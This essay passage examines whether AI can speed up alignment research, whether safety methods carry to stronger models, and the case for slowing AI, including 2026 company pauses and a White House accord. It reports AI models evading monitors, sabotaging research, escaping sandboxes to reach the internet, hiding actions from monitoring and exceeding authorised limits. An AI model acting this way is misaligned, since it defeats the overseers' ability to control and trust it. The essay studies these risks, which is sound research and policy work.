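A weak point in their argument is that people also make errors in alignment research and might make more of them. Researchers could measure whether AI research is worse. Bowkis and colleagues suggest planting errors in a collection of papers to see whether reviewers find them, and giving agents problems that people have solved too recently for the agents to know the answers. Until someone does this on a large scale, the claim that AI errors will be harder to spot is plausible but untested.

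The danger is greater if the AI researcher is misaligned. It could hide an unwelcome result or leave a flaw in its successor's training, and running more copies of it would then produce false confidence faster. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An AI determined to sabotage the research might evade detection more often, since Mythos 5.1 got some of its hidden tasks past Anthropic's monitor.

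In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith separates the problem that people might fail to evaluate honest work correctly from the problem that the AI might be working against them. He suggests automating experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else, including methods for detecting scheming. This order is sensible because people can repeat an experiment even when they don't trust whoever ran it. It works only if the checking improves before developers have to rely on research they can't check.

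Another precaution is to stop the AI from changing the standard it has to meet. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly improves a model's safety training, but each change must pass a fixed test covering several goals. This keeps the standard from gradually falling, though a fixed test can't detect a harm that it doesn't measure.

### Do methods carry from one model to the next?

Barnett's chain also requires methods that work on one model to work on its successor. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that methods developed on weak, safe systems would fail on systems powerful enough to be dangerous, where developers might not get a second attempt.

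A 2026 reassessment of the list, which started a long debate, agreed with much of it but argued that this point proved less than it seemed to. It argued that developers need the methods for GPT-5.2, not those for GPT-3, to work on GPT-5.4, and can then improve them before the next model. The sudden jump in capability that Yudkowsky feared had not happened by then, although companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. The reassessment gave more credit to Paul Christiano, who had replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that AI systems would become useful for research gradually, through training on many short tasks.

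Critics replied that steady progress can still cross a threshold suddenly. Suppose capability rises by one point a month, and a model needs 50 points to fool the tests its developer relies on. Tests that are informative at 49 points may be worthless at 51, even though the model has improved no faster than before. A long record of successful upgrades below 50 is little evidence that the upgrade past 50 will succeed. The worry is more concrete because models are getting better at recognising tests, which they must do before they can deliberately cheat on them.

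Experiments on transferring methods have given mixed results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it did as well as a strong model trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting known methods. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

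But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had applied it poorly, and noted that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents had worked with.

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing Barnett's chain. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

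This is a success for a weaker model aligning a stronger one, but the two models are only 2 points apart on Epoch AI's index, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Sonnet 5 was also working towards the same audit that produced the final score, while Anthropic's normal training had to deal with many problems outside those ten. The early version had already learned some good behaviour from its first round of training.

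The two sides disagree about the step from a model that can't fool its supervisors to one that can, and no experiment has tested that step yet. If it comes before AI can cause a disaster, safety research that relies on AI has an earlier deadline. In the example with six years of safety work left, suppose models could fool their supervisors after two years of progress at today's pace instead of three. AI would then have to speed up safety research three times as much as capability research, and racing would leave less time to study each model.

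## Can the order in which technologies arrive be changed?

If AI can't speed up safety research enough, delaying dangerous systems could still give developers enough time to prepare. Differential technological development combines the two approaches by speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones.

In the 2002 passage that introduced the term, which Nielsen quotes in full, Bostrom wrote that it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban is completely effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. But people have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and therefore perhaps over which comes first. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers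 could attack with it.

The order can matter even if every technology arrives eventually. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that people could have invented vaccines before they began crossing oceans. He thinks this would have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas, although someone would also have had to vaccinate the people living there.

One way to change the order is to speed up protection. A powerful quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others are racing to introduce encryption it couldn't break.

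Another way to change the order is to delay the dangerous technology. In 1995 a United Nations conference adopted a ban on laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Countries have shown little interest in such weapons since, but they have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get around the ban.

People can also choose a safer design that provides the same benefit. Solar panels, for example, can replace power stations that burn fossil fuels. Their price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11% of its earlier price. Early buyers make the safer option cheaper for later ones.

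It isn't always clear which technologies are protective. Nielsen notes that a missile shield might make a country more willing to attack first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it could help control nanotechnology. Experts can also miss a danger. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated the work and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

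### When can people hold a technology back?

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce the rules. Hardly anyone wants to clone a human, so bans on human cloning have held. Recreational drugs are popular and easy to make in secret, and decades of enforcement have not eliminated them.

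Frontier AI meets only the condition about facilities. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print such chips. The United States has used that near-monopoly to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. But demand for AI is huge, and no single authority governs it. Once someone has trained a model, others can copy it and run it on much less equipment.

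Restraint becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose ten companies consider building a system that is too dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Sandberg and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

The same arithmetic helps protective work. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of seeing the value of a good safety project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pay for it. Sandberg therefore emphasizes speeding up protection, which needs one willing funder, more than restraint, which needs everyone to agree.

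### Grace's case for slowing AI

Katja Grace, who led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it as unrealistic. They had spent a decade and a half, she wrote, on the wildly ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence. By slowing AI, she means reducing AI progress in general, moving effort to less risky projects, or halting some kinds of work until developers are confident that the work is safe.

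She argues that restraint is common, even when a technology is valuable. Safety and ethical concerns have slowed nuclear power and the genetic modification of food and humans. Economic pressure can also be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

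These examples show that people can hold back a valuable technology for years, but not that they choose the right ones to hold back. Grace's list includes an American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. Nuclear power is far safer than coal, so slowing its adoption probably caused deaths.

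Grace also disputes the idea that rivals force everyone to race. In one of her models, two sides each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If only one side builds and nothing goes wrong, it takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both sides lose 10. These are the average results, with yours first:

| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
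|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| You build | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other, waiting if its rival waits and building if its rival builds. Two sides that trust each other can therefore agree to wait, and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

With these payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice if it is above 90%. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building the AI. If the loss from a disaster is 100 units instead of 10, building while the rival waits stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. But if the rival is certain to build, building too is still the better choice until the risk reaches 90%. So making both sides more afraid of AI isn't enough to stop a race,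 because each also needs a reason to believe that the other will wait.

Grace thinks even a couple of extra years would be valuable. Safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when COVID-19 spread. She acknowledges reasons to wait before slowing down. For example, safety research may work better on more advanced systems, so a developer that can delay only briefly might do better to delay later. She tentatively favours slowing AI, but her main claim is that people should take the option seriously.

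### What the companies stopped in 2026

AI companies held back several times in 2026, mostly after their agents had got out of test or training environments.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reward-based training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
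| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Its next model | At least six weeks |

The August details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

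OpenAI's September training pause is the best-documented pause. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed them, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

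The pause therefore led to real repairs, but OpenAI decided for itself when they were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risks, had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

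Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withholding a model protects the public from its misuse, but does less about the danger that led to the September pause, because that danger arose inside the company during training.

These delays were short compared with the pace of AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every 129 days, it grows by about 6% in 11 days and 25% in six weeks. In the earlier example, safety research needed six years and dangerous systems were three years away, leaving a three-year shortfall. Even if every developer had stopped during the September and November delays and all safety research had continued, the total of about 53 days would have covered only 5% of that shortfall.

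Other developers didn't stop during OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic must have trained the model earlier, so the pause can't have caused the work, but a delay at one company doesn't hold back the whole field.

So companies will stop for days or weeks to repair a specific fault, even in a close race. These pauses don't show whether companies would wait years for an answer to a research question.

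### The proposals to slow down together

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed a more coordinated approach, with independent evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators can make a slowdown easier to verify, which is what Grace's two rivals need. But promising to admit them doesn't delay any model, and an agreement on pace requires the other companies to join.

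On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is one page long and voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team would check the monitoring, an outside auditor would check it again, and an independent committee of the board would make sure the company fixed any problems.

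The accord doesn't require anyone to pause and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". But officials have other ways to pressure the companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, is investigating several of them, and a new government task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI.

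The accord gained deadlines after a meeting on 3 December. The White House said the companies would set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" hold their first board reviews by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord lets the companies decide how fast to advance capability, but it will have sped up protection a little if they meet these deadlines.

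### Safe and dangerous technologies share foundations

People can change the order only if they can develop protective technologies without also developing dangerous ones. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them (quoted in Nielsen 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*).

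During tests in the September pause, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Finding such a flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it, so a company that trains agents to be better defenders also makes them better attackers.

Even so, people can sometimes control the order in which they use a shared skill. OpenAI told Brotli's developers about the flaw, and they released corrected versions. The developers had already fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but the fix protected almost nobody until they released it. A protective technology has to reach people, not just be invented, before the danger does.

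Sandberg advises choosing protections that act directly on a known danger and have few other effects. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good candidate, because better screening does little to help anyone make a pathogen. Much AI safety research fits this advice poorly, because a method that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more useful too.

### Would a pause help less careful developers?

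A common objection to slowing AI is that only conscientious developers would do it, leaving the most powerful systems to companies or countries that care less about safety. Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Grace replies that a careful developer can often do more good by improving its rival's safety than by beating it. In one of her examples, the rival puts all its effort into capability, and half of the careful developer's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. The careful developer does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it is then certain to lose the race. She admits that different numbers could easily change the answer. The answer also depends on the rival using the safety research, which a developer with no interest in safety might ignore.

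She also objects to assuming that other countries won't change course. If the United States would slow down but fears that China wouldn't, China is well placed to propose that both do. Countries with very different cultures have also adopted similar limits on some technologies, such as the genetic modification of humans, without a treaty. However, many people expect AI to let a country dominate the world, which no country expects from genetically modifying humans.

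The objection is strongest against a long pause by one company and weakest against a verified agreement among the leaders. It is also weaker against short pauses for repairs, because a company months ahead of its less careful rivals can lose eleven days and keep its lead.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Matthew Barnett argues that advanced AI could bring medical advances that save people who would otherwise die of disease or old age. About 68 million people will die in an average year over the next decade, so 680 million would die during a ten-year pause, or 8.3% of everyone now alive. If the pause cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, it would save, on average, only 1% of everyone now alive. On these figures, and counting only people alive today, each year of delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points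 to be worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that AI would have prevented every one of those deaths. If it would have prevented only a tenth of them, a year's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by just 0.08 points. New treatments also take years to test, and some medical research could continue during a pause in frontier AI. Barnett's method is still a fair way to weigh a delay, and it gives a strong argument against a long pause that does little to lower the risk.

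Many advocates of delay wouldn't accept his restriction to people alive today. They argue that extinction would destroy nearly all the value the future could hold, while a delay would only postpone that value, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify waiting for years. This looks like utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, no matter whose it is.

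Barnett argues that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation at all, but AI systems that replaced humanity could go on to build one of their own. A utilitarian has no reason to value that civilisation less simply because its members aren't human. The utilitarian case for delay therefore needs another premise, such as that AI systems won't be conscious, that they will suffer, or that they will care about worse things than humans do. Barnett accepts that someone could defend such a premise, but he thinks most advocates of delay rely instead on an unstated preference for the human species.

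He is right that the argument has a gap, but doubt about AI consciousness may be enough to fill it. Suppose a utilitarian thinks AI systems have a 50% chance of being conscious and that, if they are, their civilisation would be as good as ours. Replacing humanity would still lose half of the future's value on average, which is a greater loss than a few years of delay. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could also turn out to be much better than ours.

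The objection matters less to people who aren't utilitarians. They don't need a theory of the far future to oppose an AI that might kill them and their children. Barnett himself agrees that everyone's death would be terrible.

### Can alignment research bring the danger closer?

In his 2024 notes on differential technological development, Nielsen counted successful alignment work as an example of it. A year later he had become much more critical. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people working on alignment have probably made a catastrophe more likely. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

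He thinks the main danger is the power a superintelligence would provide, whether a person or the machine itself used it. A superintelligence might discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way to kill most of humanity. An obedient system could give that recipe to a doomsday cult as easily as a disobedient one could use it.

Companies can refuse to build systems that would help such a cult, but armies, open-source groups and criminals will want models without those limits. Removing the limits can be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to give much more help with making pandemic agents. In Nielsen's view, alignment therefore protects people only from systems whose owners want them aligned.

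Alignment makes AI easier to sell. Training on human feedback turned crude and sometimes offensive chatbots into a product that the public and governments would accept. ChatGPT's success then drew enormous investment into the race for more powerful systems. If Nielsen is right, research meant to reduce the danger from AI helped make that danger arrive sooner.

The history supports part of this. People preferred a small model trained on human feedback to a model a hundred times larger without that training, so the training had commercial value. But companies would have had good reason to develop it even without safety concerns, and nobody has measured how much alignment researchers sped up its arrival. The argument is also weaker for work that customers don't reward, such as looking for rare failures.

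Nielsen doesn't want developers to leave superintelligent systems unaligned. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps up to a point but isn't the same as swimming fast. He suggests safety researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens defences and governance elsewhere. He admits he doesn't see a complete plan and says he hopes he is wrong.

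### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* and argue that safety measures could increase the eventual harm even if they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would make each move safer but let her climb higher before she fell. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from higher up would kill her, so it is kinder to refuse her the chalk.

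The argument about AI has four premises:

- A serious safety failure will happen.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached at that point.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle and ask readers which premise is false. They don't apply it to sterile surgical instruments or aircraft checklists, because those precautions don't obviously make the technology more dangerous over time.

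The puzzle depends heavily on its focus on the first failure. Suppose that, as AI becomes more powerful, a failure does 1 unit of damage in the first year, 4 in the second, 9 in the third and so on. Suppose also that a safety measure cuts the annual chance of failure from 50% to 10%.

| | Without the measure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first failure | 2 years | 10 years |
| Average damage from the first failure | 6 | 190 |
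| Average damage over ten years if development continues after every failure | 193 | 39 |

The measure makes things about thirty times worse if the first failure ends AI development, but it prevents four fifths of the damage over those ten years if developers carry on. In the climbing analogy, a fall ends the climb, but AI companies resumed work within weeks of the incidents in 2026. Those incidents were far smaller than the failures Cappelen and colleagues consider, which kill at least 10,000 people. A disaster on that scale might stop development for much longer.

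They consider a similar reply, which they call Holism, that we should look at all the consequences of a safety measure and not only at the first failure. People might learn from the failure, for example, or AI might do enough good beforehand to outweigh it. They answer that people may learn too slowly to keep up with AI, and that it is dangerous to gamble on the benefits being larger. They also suggest, in an argument close to Nielsen's, that AI which seems safe will attract more money, so that the worst disaster comes sooner.

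Another reply, optimism, is to reject the premise that a serious failure is certain. If the yearly chance of failure starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that one ever happens is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so steadily. Safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. They also argue that using AI for protection won't remove the problem, because it could be disastrous if AI's power to harm exceeded its power to protect even briefly. If the yearly chance never falls below some fixed level, even 1%, a failure will happen eventually. But it might take a century, and people could stop making AI more powerful before then.

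The remaining reply, Mitigation, is to limit the damage, like putting a net under a climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation has the same weaknesses as other safety measures and that some harms, such as deaths, are irreversible. They concede that a measure that both prevents failures and softens them could be worthwhile. Their example is handles on the rock face, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips.

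Whether safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails depends partly on developers. Monitoring can have that effect if a company uses it to justify running a model it would otherwise have kept switched off. If the company adds monitoring but keeps the same limit on capability, it gets the benefit of monitoring without running a more powerful model.
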